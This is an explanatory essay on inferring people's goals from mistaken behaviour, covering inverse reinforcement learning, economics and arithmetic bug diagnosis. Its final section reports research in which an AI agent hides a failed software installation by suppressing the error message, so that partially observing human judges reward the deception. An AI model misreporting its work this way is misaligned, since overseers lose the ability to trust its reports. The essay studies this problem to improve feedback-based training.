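| What the pupil wants | How the pupil gets from there to an answer |
|---|---|
| The right total | Adds, but never resets the carry |
| Whatever they do in fact write | Picks the answer they want most |
| Nothing in particular | Writes from habit, whatever they want |
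| To avoid whatever they do in fact write | Picks the answer they want least |
| To avoid the right total | Reverses the goal, then adds without resetting the carry |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle rows degenerate. The last row is an example of a general trick. For any planner $p$, define a planner $-p$ that does with each reward function what $p$ would do with its negative. Then $-p$ with the reward function $-R$ gives the same policy as $p$ with $R$, so for every explanation of a person's behaviour, there is another that fits the same behaviour but has the person wanting exactly the opposite.

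Inverse reinforcement learning already had other, milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward doesn't change anyone's choices, but this ambiguity is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch someone who never makes mistakes do enough different tasks. More tasks don't help when the planner is unknown, because it can have a different flaw in each one.

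A machine that knew nothing about the right reward function could not avoid the risk of large losses by acting cautiously either. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a result by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the machine does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half the maximum possible. This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show that such a reward function is plausible.

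### Why the simplest explanation is not the right one

Scientists always have more theories than their data can rule out, and they usually prefer the simple ones. Few people would take the fourth row of the table seriously, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it is not needlessly complicated, so a preference for simplicity does not rule it out.

They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both. If a pair fits the person, running its planner on its reward function gives the person's policy. This takes little extra code, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. Building a degenerate pair from the policy also takes little extra code. For example, "reward 1 for whatever the policy does, and 0 for anything else" is a single short instruction. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting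 pair can be.

The true pair has to reproduce the same policy and also specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes a lot of information. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of this bias would have to include its strength for each person and product, and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

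A common way to favour simplicity is to halve the prior probability for each extra bit of program. If the true pair needed 100 more bits than a degenerate one, it would start out about $10^{30}$ times less probable. Since both predict the person's behaviour perfectly, no observation could change that ratio.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex, but their arguments are mostly qualitative. The problem of the opposite goal doesn't depend on this conjecture, because the program for the opposite-goal twin needs only two added minus signs. If these add three bits, simplicity would favour the true goal by at most 8 to 1, leaving at least an 11% chance that the person wants the reverse.

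### How much depends on the premises

The theorem assumes that the observer knows the person's whole policy. This makes the observer's job easier, so dropping the assumption won't make the inference possible. A policy contains everything a person does, including everything they say, but not how their brain produces it, so the theorem doesn't cover evidence about what happens inside the brain.

The assumption that any planner is possible matters more. If an observer could exclude planners that ignore or reverse goals, only the first two rows of the table would remain. Some people have proposed requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, which would exclude the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could divide situations into two groups and suppose that the person ignores their goals in one group and follows them perfectly in the other. They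 also find that penalising programs for running slowly, as well as for being long, doesn't help. These replies are convincing against rules based only on complexity, but they don't apply to restrictions based on what we know about people, which Armstrong and Mindermann recommend.

The length of a program also depends on the programming language. The result would be false in a language designed to express the true pair as the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit the result to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition. This is a small weakness, because the result only requires a handful of operations, such as reversing a sign, to be short, as they are in ordinary languages. Anyone designing a language to break the result would also have to know the true pair already.

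### The same problem in economics

Economists who study dynamic discrete choice try to infer what people want from a series of decisions, such as when to replace a car. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares this work with its counterpart in machine learning. The economists have an advantage over Armstrong and Mindermann's observer because they fix the planner in advance. They assume people do what is best given their rewards, their beliefs about what their actions will lead to, and how much they discount the future, apart from random influences that the observer can't see.

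That is still not enough, because there are more numbers to infer than behaviour provides. With ten situations and two possible actions in each, a complete record of behaviour gives ten numbers, the probability of taking one of the actions in each situation. The rewards alone are twenty numbers, and beliefs about which situation will follow each action add another 180.

One reward function always fits:

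$$\hat{r}(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the person takes action $a$ in situation $s$. Suppose someone takes an umbrella on 80% of cloudy mornings. The formula gives a reward of log 0.8 = −0.22 for taking it and log 0.2 = −1.61 for leaving it. The choice rule used for the hungry diner, with $\alpha = 1$, turns these rewards back into probabilities of exactly 80% and 20%. With these rewards, no situation is better than any other, so the person never has a reason to plan ahead. They value the actions for their own sake, like the pupil who wants to write 1345.

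The difference appears when circumstances change. If someone who took the umbrella to stay dry moves to a city where they know clouds never bring rain, they will mostly leave it at home. The logarithmic reward predicts that they will still take it four days in five. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that some reward fits any policy that gives every action some probability, but that reward need not be the one people really have if they don't choose the way the model assumes.

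The logarithmic reward belongs to a large family. Take any reward function $r$ that fits, pick any number $h(s)$ for each situation, and define

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[h(s')] - h(s)$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $\beta$ is the discount factor. The person receives a bonus for the situation they are about to enter and pays it back on arrival, so their choices stay the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out that this ambiguity remains however rich the data are, even when the observer knows $\beta$ and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another.

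Economists can infer more from behaviour by adding assumptions. One is rational expectations, which means that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. In the prize example, where the true chance is 25%, an economist who assumed this would conclude that the prize is worth 20 to the buyer. If the buyer had believed the chance was 50%, that estimate would be double the real value. Rational expectations is convenient for measuring what people want, but it rules out the mistaken beliefs that someone diagnosing errors is looking for.

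Another approach is to fix the reward of one action in each situation. Rawat and Rust describe research on readers of serial fiction that sets the reward for stopping at zero. They call this kind of assumption "far from innocuous", because if it is wrong, the model can fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong.

Observing people in more than one environment is a stronger remedy. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that behaviour in two environments with sufficiently different probabilities determines the rewards up to a constant. The proof keeps the planner fixed, so it doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. Without that restriction, the person could have one flaw in the first environment and another in the second.

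### When the observer knows the goal

If researchers know the reward, they can use behaviour to infer beliefs instead. In Rawat and Rust's example of professional tennis, they can reasonably assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form that beliefs can take, they can then infer from the server's choices of where to serve how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning.

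In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) used records of whether professionals served to the receiver's left, right or body to calculate each server's best strategy. They found that most elite players could significantly raise their chance of winning by serving differently. These players are making a mistake if they care only about winning, but a server protecting a sore shoulder might not be. Assuming that players care only about winning is still safer for professionals than it was for the children playing WEST, some of whom preferred bumping their opponents to winning.

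School arithmetic has the same advantage, since the worksheet sets the goal. Its answers are also far more informative than serves. A pupil can write hundreds of different numbers under a sum, so an answer of 1345 rules out nearly every procedure. A server chooses from three directions, and a serve to the left shows only that left seemed best, not by how much. The rainfall program falls between these cases, because the code was detailed but students chose their own plans for reaching the assigned goal.

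*Who is More Bayesian* (2025) shows how coarse choices can hide beliefs. It examines experiments in which people decide which of two cages, A or B, a sample came from. Someone who always picks the more probable cage will pick A whether they think its probability is 51% or 99%. So even when the observer knows the person's goal, infinitely many wrong beliefs produce exactly the same choices as correct ones. Beliefs are easier to infer if people choose more erratically when the two options look close. Someone who thinks A's probability is 51% will then pick it only slightly more than half the time, so how often they pick A reveals their belief. But the observer must know how the noise works, and it can be hard to distinguish people with correct beliefs who choose very noisily from people with wrong beliefs.

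A more ambitious approach uses a detailed model of the planner to recover goals and beliefs together. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) assumes that people decide how much costly information to gather and then choose well given what they have learned. A researcher who has recovered people's utilities and the cost of information can also recover their beliefs, even if these are incorrect. However, a researcher who doesn't already know the beliefs can recover only certain features of one part of the utility.

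### Mistakes that choices can reveal

In *Choices, situations, and happiness* (2008), the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue that choices alone can't settle what people want, even with unlimited data and perfect rationality. They therefore don't see this as a special problem for theories that allow mistakes. Suppose a woman dislikes having less money than someone else, but dislikes hurting others even more. She will never do anything about the gap, so her choices will never show that it bothers her. Economists usually assume that such cases are rare. Since everyone has to make assumptions that choices can't confirm, Kőszegi and Rabin would rather make sensible ones about preferences than assume that people make no mistakes.

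*Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* starts with a person choosing between two gambles on a fair coin. It assumes that she values money equally whether the coin lands heads or tails, a preference that is hard to doubt.

| Gamble | Heads pays | Tails pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 85 | 120 | 102.50 |
| Y | 120 | 90 | 105 |

If she hasn't seen any flips, she picks Y. After three heads in a row, she picks X. A risk-neutral person would pick X only if she thought the chance of tails was above 54%. After three tails, she makes a similar sacrifice to bet on heads. The natural explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely.

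In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008), Kőszegi and Rabin describe a way to measure such a belief exactly. The person names a cutoff between 0 and 1, and the experimenter draws a random number $r$. If $r$ is below the cutoff, the person wins a dollar with probability $1 - r$ if the coin lands tails. Otherwise, they win a dollar with probability $r$ if it lands heads. Someone who wants the dollar does best by naming the probability they give to tails. This avoids the ambiguity in the prize example because both sides pay the same dollar, so the cutoff depends only on the belief.

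An observer who knows about the mistake can use it to infer other preferences. Suppose that after six heads the same person chooses between two bets. The first gives her blueberries if the next flip is tails and huckleberries if it is heads, and the second swaps the fruits. If she prefers the first, she must like blueberries more, because she thinks tails is more likely. An observer who had explained her earlier bets as a fondness for betting on change could not infer which fruit she prefers.

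Kőszegi and Rabin concede that a fully rational model can always reproduce the behaviour, by assuming that the woman enjoys betting on tails after heads and on heads after tails. They are surely right to reject these preferences as "wacky", but they do so because of a view about what people are like. The bets fit both these preferences and a mistaken belief about the coin, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies they must.

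The method works for the coin but fails if the person already has a stake in the event. For example, an investor will be poorer if the stock market crashes, and an extra dollar might then be worth twice as much to them. Even if they thought the chance of a crash was only 40%, they would prefer a dollar bet on a crash to the same bet against one, because 0.4 × 2 is more than 0.6 × 1. As with the prize, we can't separate their beliefs from their values by looking at their choice.

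An observer can also be sure that someone made a mistake without knowing which one. Kőszegi and Rabin imagine a pregnant woman who expects and prefers to give birth without anaesthetic, but asks for it during labour. The choice to respect is her later one if she underestimated the pain, but her earlier one if she knew what she wanted and lacked the self-control to go through with it.

Further evidence could help decide between these explanations. Kőszegi and Rabin cite a study by Giordano and colleagues of long-term heroin addicts. Those who were currently satisfied paid less for a future dose of a heroin substitute than those who were craving. When people misjudge their future wants in this way, their predictions vary with how they feel now. If women's predictions about anaesthetic changed with the pain they were in when asked, underestimation would become the better explanation.

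### Borrowing the assumptions people already make

Separating goals from mistakes requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about which parts of behaviour express what a person wants and which parts are mistakes. Two examples are that a coin flip doesn't change the value of a dollar and that pupils want the right total. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the need for these assumptions to Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. They also note that people constantly judge each other to be irrational, and often agree. People must therefore share normative assumptions that they did not get from observation alone.

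Armstrong's *Figuring out what Alice wants* builds on this with an example. Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She has a very strong hand and calls his bet. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may love Bob, want him to win, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. Normally we could find out by seeing what she does in other situations, such as after glimpsing Bob's cards. But Armstrong argues that a possible agent could want love and still act in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. We don't consider that agent because no human is like that.

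He concludes that the problem is "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Researchers don't have to derive the right normative assumptions from first principles if they can extract the ones people already use to understand each other. Those assumptions would exclude most of the strange rows in the pupil's table at once.

A reader objected that the methods people use to infer each other's preferences are just as hard to identify from behaviour as the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed that the methods were no easier to identify, but thought researchers could avoid the theorem's limit by looking inside the person. He and Mindermann illustrate this with two programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone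 who reads the code can see the difference.

Reading the code works only if a variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents the chance of winning, and brains have no labelled variables. Armstrong admits that his appeal to neuroscience is for now mostly at the "science fiction superpowers" end of the spectrum.

Shared assumptions can also be wrong, as they may have been about temptation in Evans and colleagues' experiments. Not everyone shares them, either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Borrowing human judgment is probably the most useful of the replies, because all the others need some of it to start. But it gives a machine the ordinary view of what people want, along with any mistakes in that view.

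### Changing beliefs, asking people and comparing their values

Telling a ticket buyer the true odds can't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because their observer already knows how the person would respond in every experiment. But it can separate the explanations that an ordinary observer takes seriously, just as 81 − 38 separates two subtraction bugs. To interpret the result, the observer has to assume that the new information changed the buyer's belief but not how much the buyer values the prize. That is often reasonable for odds, but it would be less so if learning that few people win made the prize seem more glamorous.

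Another approach is to ask people what they regard as a mistake. Nielsen, in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, gave people an incentive to report which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow. Under a typical rule, someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. Participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the rules and changed their choices to fit. This evidence is valuable because the standard comes from the person who made the choice, not from the observer.

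Relying on people's second thoughts still requires the assumption that these are better than their first ones. Slovic and Tversky, whom Armstrong and Mindermann cite, found that people sometimes changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument for one of the answers. People may also take an experimenter's invitation to reconsider as a hint that they got it wrong.

In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes that a machine should count something as a bias only if the person endorses calling it one, but he notes that the machine could influence what people endorse by choosing which questions to ask. His partial remedy is to use only evidence that the machine can't affect, such as the person's behaviour over the past year. Even then, people's statements and actions can conflict, and the record doesn't show which to believe. An addict may say that they want to continue,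 although they would have said the opposite before they were addicted.

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that people value many things because of what those things lead to, so an observer can infer some of a person's values from others. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten other things the cousin presumably cares about. An observer can therefore infer what a person wants even in situations where nobody has watched that person act.

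It helps less with separating values from beliefs. His example is Miriam, who gets vaccinated because she doesn't want flu. If vaccination has no value to her in itself, it is worth

$$\text{how much she thinks it lowers her risk} \times \text{how bad flu would be for her}.$$

Suppose the vaccine is worth 10 to her. As in the prize example, the observer can't tell whether avoiding flu is worth 100 to her and she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk by 10 percentage points, or avoiding flu is worth 50 and she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk by 20. Learning that wearing a mask is worth 5 to her would let the observer infer that she thinks the vaccine lowers her risk twice as much as the mask does. The observer still couldn't tell how much she minds flu, because each new precaution adds another unknown belief.

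Knowing one of Miriam's beliefs would be enough to work out the other, along with how bad she considers flu. If she accepts a leaflet's claim that the vaccine lowers her risk by 10 points, then she puts the harm of flu at 100 and thinks the mask lowers the risk by 5 points. But this works only if she has no other reason to want or avoid either precaution and acts consistently on her values. If she dreaded flu but kept putting off the vaccine appointment, an observer using this method would conclude that she hardly minded flu.

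## What goes wrong when the assumed mistakes are not the real ones

VanLehn warned that a program whose library lacks a pupil's bug may "totally misdiagnose" the pupil by explaining the errors as a combination of other bugs. The wrong combination can even fit the pupil's answers perfectly.

Suppose a pupil subtracts in each column where the upper digit is larger and copies the lower digit in every other column. The library lacks this rule but contains two narrower bugs, 0 − N = N and N − N = N.

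| Sum | Pupil's answer | The two library bugs together | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 − 23 | 33 | 33 | 27 |
| 34 − 14 | 24 | 24 | 20 |
| 79 − 25 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| 81 − 38 (new) | 58 | 43 | 43 |

After three sums, the program has a perfect match. It would report that the pupil has trouble with zeros and equal digits but can borrow, when in fact the pupil never borrows.

Even a good library has such gaps. When VanLehn added 44 bugs derived from theory to DEBUGGY's library, he found six of them in real pupils' work. The gap was small, since those six bugs occurred only 20 times in 1,147 papers. One of them, Only-Do-Units, seems from its name to describe a pupil who never moves past the units column. Brown and VanLehn had classed that procedure as a star-bug, too absurd for any pupil to have.

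The library did far worse on unfamiliar work. VanLehn's simulated pupils produced 893 test papers, and DEBUGGY's original 103 bugs could match only 1% of them exactly or almost exactly. With the 44 new bugs, which VanLehn had chosen to fit these papers, the figure was 69%. The test was harsh, because many of the simulated pupils followed procedures that no child would. Still, a library that is nearly complete for one group of pupils may be poor for another.

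### Good predictions, wrong goal

The same thing can happen when an observer infers goals. Researchers call an assumed model of human behaviour misspecified when it does not match how people really behave. Steinhardt and Evans argue that a misspecified model can predict what people do and still get their preferences wrong, because researchers fit the model to actions and never observe the preferences.

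In one example, someone does 99 days of boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys boring work will predict their behavior correctly on 99 days out of 100. A system that infers the real goal could be right every day, but a small fault elsewhere in its model can make it look worse than the first system.

For example, suppose a person does boring work every day without skipping. The first system predicts a 99% chance each day that the person will do the work. The second system knows the person's goal but expects people to skip one day in ten.

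| What the system assumes | Calculation | Probability of the whole record |
|---|---|---|
| The person enjoys boring work | 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01 | 0.0037 |
| The person wants the goal but skips one day in ten | 0.9¹⁰⁰ | 0.000027 |

The record is about 140 times as probable under the wrong goal as under the right one. If the plan had taken 200 days, the record would be about 1.9 million times as probable under the wrong goal.

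The error appears when a shortcut to the goal becomes available. The first system predicts that the person will keep doing the boring work. If the system is meant to help, it may not mention the shortcut, or it may look for more of the boring work to give them.

Steinhardt and Evans argue that a system with the right goal doesn't always predict the details of a person's behavior, such as how they go about the work, better than one with the wrong goal. For example, linguists think sentences have a tree structure, but language models that treated text as a plain sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees.

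They also simulated an observer watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. An observer who allows only for noise is very confident after six days that Alice doesn't think the task is worth the effort. When she finishes it, the observer's estimate returns to about where it started, because the observer now attributes all her choices to noise. An observer who also allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that she thinks the task isn't worth the effort.

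### Which wrong assumptions are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which wrong assumptions about a person's behaviour still let an observer infer a good enough reward function. The observer has unlimited data and assumes one rule linking rewards to behaviour, while the person follows another. An assumption passes their weaker test if the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one, and their stricter test if that function ranks all policies correctly.

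| What the observer assumes | When the best policies are still right | When the whole ranking is still right |
|---|---|---|
| People always act optimally | Under no other behaviour | Not guaranteed even if the assumption is true |
| People choose better actions more often, by the rule used for the hungry diner | If people take the best action most often in every situation | If only the assumed noise level is wrong |

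A wrong noise level is harmless because it only rescales the rewards and leaves their order unchanged.

The weaker test is much easier to pass. Suppose a diner likes noodles best, then the café, then donuts, but often gives in to donuts. They choose noodles 50% of the time, donuts 30% and the café 20%. The observer gets the favourite right but ranks donuts above the café, an error that matters only when the noodle shop is closed. If temptation made donuts the most frequent choice, the observer would get the favourite wrong too. Occasional slips usually leave the best action the most frequent one, but a bug may make a worse action more frequent.

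None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong account of what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even the tiniest error in either can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. On their scale from 0 to 1, the inferred reward function can be about 0.5 from the true one, which means that the two have almost nothing in common.

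The bonuses that cancel on arrival help explain why. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus of 900 for heading towards a situation exactly cancels a penalty of 1,000 one step later, so an observer who assumes 0.9 can't rule out a reward function that contains both. If the person's discount factor is really 0.91, the penalty counts as 910, leaving a net loss of 10. That loss could outweigh everything the person cares about, and a larger bonus with a matching penalty would make it larger.

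This is a worst case. An observer with good reason to exclude such strange rewards may do much better, and Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can remove their counterexamples. They make a similar concession about another result, that a tiny change in behaviour can lead to badly wrong inferences under any model in which behaviour varies smoothly with reward. The proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between their options. If someone chooses tea 50.1% of the time, a measurement of 49.9% reverses the inferred preference, but that person hardly minds which drink they get.

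*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for slightly mistaken experts. If a reward function close to the true one explains an expert's behaviour in every environment considered, the learned reward will work about as well in new environments as the expert does, apart from the usual error from limited data. That condition covers someone who slightly misunderstands the task, but it wouldn't cover a false belief that looks like different preferences in different environments.

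### How fast the error grows

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether better models of people reliably give better estimates of their rewards. They begin by constructing a worst case. A simple illustration is a person who sets a dial between 0 and 1. The person wants low settings but is also oddly drawn to a very narrow range around 0.7. The range is so narrow that the observer's model predicts the person's behaviour almost exactly. But if the only choice the observer sees is 0.7, they will conclude that the person wants high settings.

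The proof places the oddity exactly where the observer happens to look, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice. Under a further condition, they prove that

$$\text{expected squared error in the reward} \le \frac{2}{c} \times D.$$

Here $D$ measures the average difference between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions in the situations the person visits. Halving $D$ halves the limit on the error. $c$ is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. The condition is roughly that if making chocolate more rewarding has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, making chocolate even more rewarding will never make them more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition.

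Hong and colleagues' limit covers a slightly wrong discount factor, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, but the two results assume different things about what the observer already knows. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward function, and in their experiments the observer has to infer only one number, so the reward cannot contain a hidden bonus of 900. Their hopeful result therefore applies when the observer knows the form of the reward, while Skalse and Abate's pessimistic result applies when almost any reward is possible.

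In the first experiments, simulated people crossed a grid where they had a 30% chance of moving in the wrong direction. They could stop at a nearby prize worth 1 or continue to a goal whose value the observer didn't know. Some underestimated the chance of going astray, and others undervalued the future. The observer assumed they made neither mistake. The error in the inferred value grew gradually as the bias got stronger.

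Ten real people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The observer had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and mixed it with a model of near-perfect play. The error in the inferred position fell as they increased the imitation's share of the mix.

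This is weaker evidence than it seems, because every step moved the model towards the behaviour it had to explain. A researcher who adds one plausible mistake to a model doesn't know whether the change is in the right direction. For the hungry diner, adding false beliefs alone and adding temptation alone moved the inferred preference in opposite directions.

### Mistakes as evidence

A person's mistakes can also help an observer infer what the person wants. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers who differed in how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned far ahead merged between the same two cars however much they cared about speed. Short-sighted drivers also merged there if they cared less about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot, so only their driving revealed their preference.

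With four possible preferences, guessing would give the true one a probability of 25%. The table shows the probability that an observer with the correct model typically gave to the true preference, calculated from the reported scores.

| How many steps ahead the driver planned | Probability given to the true preference |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 44% |
| 7 | 25% |

Chan and colleagues tested eight kinds of irrationality in small, randomly generated tasks. Seven of them, at some strength, made an agent's behavior more informative about its goals than perfect rationality did. The exception was a distorted view of gains and losses. Arithmetic is similar, since correct answers look the same whatever method a pupil used, while the wrong answer 1345 points to a particular fault.

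The benefit depends on modelling the mistake correctly. Chan and colleagues found that treating biased people as merely noisy could give worse results than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a larger one. An observer who assumes noise will conclude that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

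Even a rough model of people's biases often helped. Assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, or the wrong form of short-sightedness, was often better than assuming random mistakes. These results all come from simulations, because nobody has a list of real people's true rewards to check against. Researchers are also trying to measure particular biases, as in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025).

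### Learning the mistakes from data

Researchers could try to learn which mistakes people make instead of guessing. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still finishes late. An observer who blamed impatience rather than the student's poor estimate might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A system that acted on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

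Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer can't learn both the planner and the rewards without assumptions. Shah and colleagues therefore assumed that people plan the same way on similar tasks. They also assumed either that people are close to optimal or that the observer knows the rewards for some tasks.

When the rewards for some maps are known, the researchers first train a neural network to predict a simulated person's moves from a map and its rewards. Then, for a new map with unknown rewards, they leave the network unchanged and adjust the rewards until the network's predictions match the observed moves.

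Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the network could only approximate planning, and this lost more accuracy than learning the bias gained. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, researchers would need to combine learning from data with what they already know about human biases.

Later work suggests that much of the difficulty came from the method. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network on behaviour with known rewards to predict the rewards directly, without modelling the planner. The network came close to the best possible score on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. On simulated robot tasks, it inferred rewards from even very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed.

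However, the people the system later observes must behave like those in the training data. The method also needs examples of behaviour with known rewards. Researchers can supply these by setting the goal, as a worksheet does. Chan and colleagues point out that if researchers instead ask people what they want, any error in the answers will go undetected.

People may also change while the observer is watching. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for modelling people's mistakes assume a fixed policy, and tries to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning.

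### Checking for a wrong model

The most useful check is to test the model in situations unlike those used to fit it. Hiding ten of the 100 days at random would probably not expose the system that infers people enjoy boring work, because there is a 90% chance that all ten would be boring days. Offering the person a short-cut would expose it. The test should also cover the situations that the system's own actions will create. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes this point about systems trained on human preferences, where a reward model that fits existing judgments can fail on the outputs that training makes more likely.

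Some errors pass even this check. Steinhardt and Evans imagine Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment always worked, perhaps because he is in denial about the health risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in many situations. Steinhardt and Evans still would not want a system meant to help Bob to offer him cigarettes, but rejecting the theory requires a normative assumption.

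An observer should also include a "none of these" explanation, such as the earlier catch-all that gives every two-digit answer a 1% chance, though it can be slow to show that the listed bugs are wrong. For the pupil who copies the lower digit, the two library bugs matched the first three answers, so with the earlier slip rates they start ahead of the catch-all by a factor of about 860,000. Each new answer that contradicts them only halves that lead, so the catch-all would need 20 such answers to overtake them.

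A quicker test, without comparing explanations, is to calculate how unlikely the new answers would be if the diagnosis were right. If the pupil has a 5% chance of slipping on each sum and slips are independent, three new answers in a row would contradict a correct diagnosis only about once in 8,000 times (0.05³). After three such answers, the program should withdraw the diagnosis, even if no other explanation on its list fits better.

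The observer can also check an inferred goal by comparing several models of how people go wrong. If the goal stays the same whether the model allows for false beliefs, temptation or both, the observer can rely on it more. If it changes, as it did for the hungry diner, the observer should report the disagreement and look for a situation that would settle it. Even models that agree might all be wrong, because they might share the same wrong discount factor. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) seeks a whole set of feasible rewards, which shows the remaining uncertainty.

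Finally, the observer should examine whatever the model treats as noise. A high estimated noise level is a warning, as it was when Alice finished her task, and so are repeated "slips" on the same kind of problem. VanLehn and his colleagues used DEBUGGY to set aside the papers it could explain, then searched the rest by hand. When they saw even a hint of a new bug, they defined it exactly and added it to the library so the program could find it in other papers. They still missed six bugs, so it is worth searching again whenever a new theory suggests mistakes nobody has looked for.

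## Learning from human judges who misunderstand what an AI did

In an early experiment on training AI from human feedback, a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball while judges watched on video. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the judges thought it had grasped it and approved. They knew what they wanted but were wrong about what had happened, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. A rating is an action, so, as in inverse planning, it depends on what the person believes as well as what they want.

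### A clean report and a hidden failure

The usual training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A judge compares two records of an AI's behaviour and picks the better one. Developers assume the judge applies the choice rule used for the hungry diner, with $\alpha = 1$, to $G$, the total value to the judge of what happened in a record. Under this rule, if the judge picks record A over record B 73% of the time, A is worth 1 more than B. Developers fit a reward function to many such choices, then train the AI to score highly on it. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, cite a proof that if the judge sees everything, these choices determine $G$ except for a constant added to every record, which doesn't affect which behaviour is best. They then study a judge who sees only part of each record and chooses by the value they expect.

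Suppose an AI agent has to install some software, and the judge sees only its final report. A successful installation is worth 2 to the judge, an admitted failure 0 and a hidden failure −3, because the judge values honesty. The agent can hide a failure by suppressing the error message, which leaves a report as clean as a successful one. If the judge thinks 80% of clean reports are true, a clean report is worth

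$$0.8 \times 2 + 0.2 \times (-3) = 1.$$

The judge therefore picks a clean report over an admitted failure 73% of the time. A judge who could see the suppressed error would pick the hidden failure only 5% of the time.

A system that takes these choices at face value assigns 1 to every record with a clean report, including the hidden failures. When the AI can't install the software, it then scores higher by hiding the failure than by admitting it.

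A system given the judge's 80% belief can write $0.8S + 0.2H = 1$, where $S$ is the value of success and $H$ the value of a hidden failure. The true values fit this equation, but so do $S = 1$ and $H = 1$, the face-value answer, and $S = 0$ and $H = 5$, which would be worse. The system needs a second kind of report to find the true values. Suppose some clean reports come with a test log, and the judge believes 95% of those and values them at 1.75. Then $0.95S + 0.05H = 1.75$, and only the true values satisfy both equations.

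| What happened | Value to the judge | Inferred at face value | Inferred with beliefs, one kind of report | Inferred with beliefs, both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 2 | 1 | Undetermined | 2 |
| Admitted failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden failure | −3 | 1 | Undetermined | −3 |

(The face-value column covers reports without a test log. With one, a hidden failure would score 1.75.)

Lang and colleagues proved that when the feedback leaves no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred values. If the system assumes the judge believes 79% of plain reports instead of 80%, it infers 1.98 for success and −2.70 for a hidden failure. A large error can reverse the inferred preference. If the system assumes the judge believes only 70% of the reports with a test log, it infers −0.5 for success and 7 for a hidden failure. The feedback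 shows that the judge prefers these reports to plain ones, but the system wrongly assumes the judge trusts them less, so it infers that the judge likes being deceived.

### Two ways of impressing the judge

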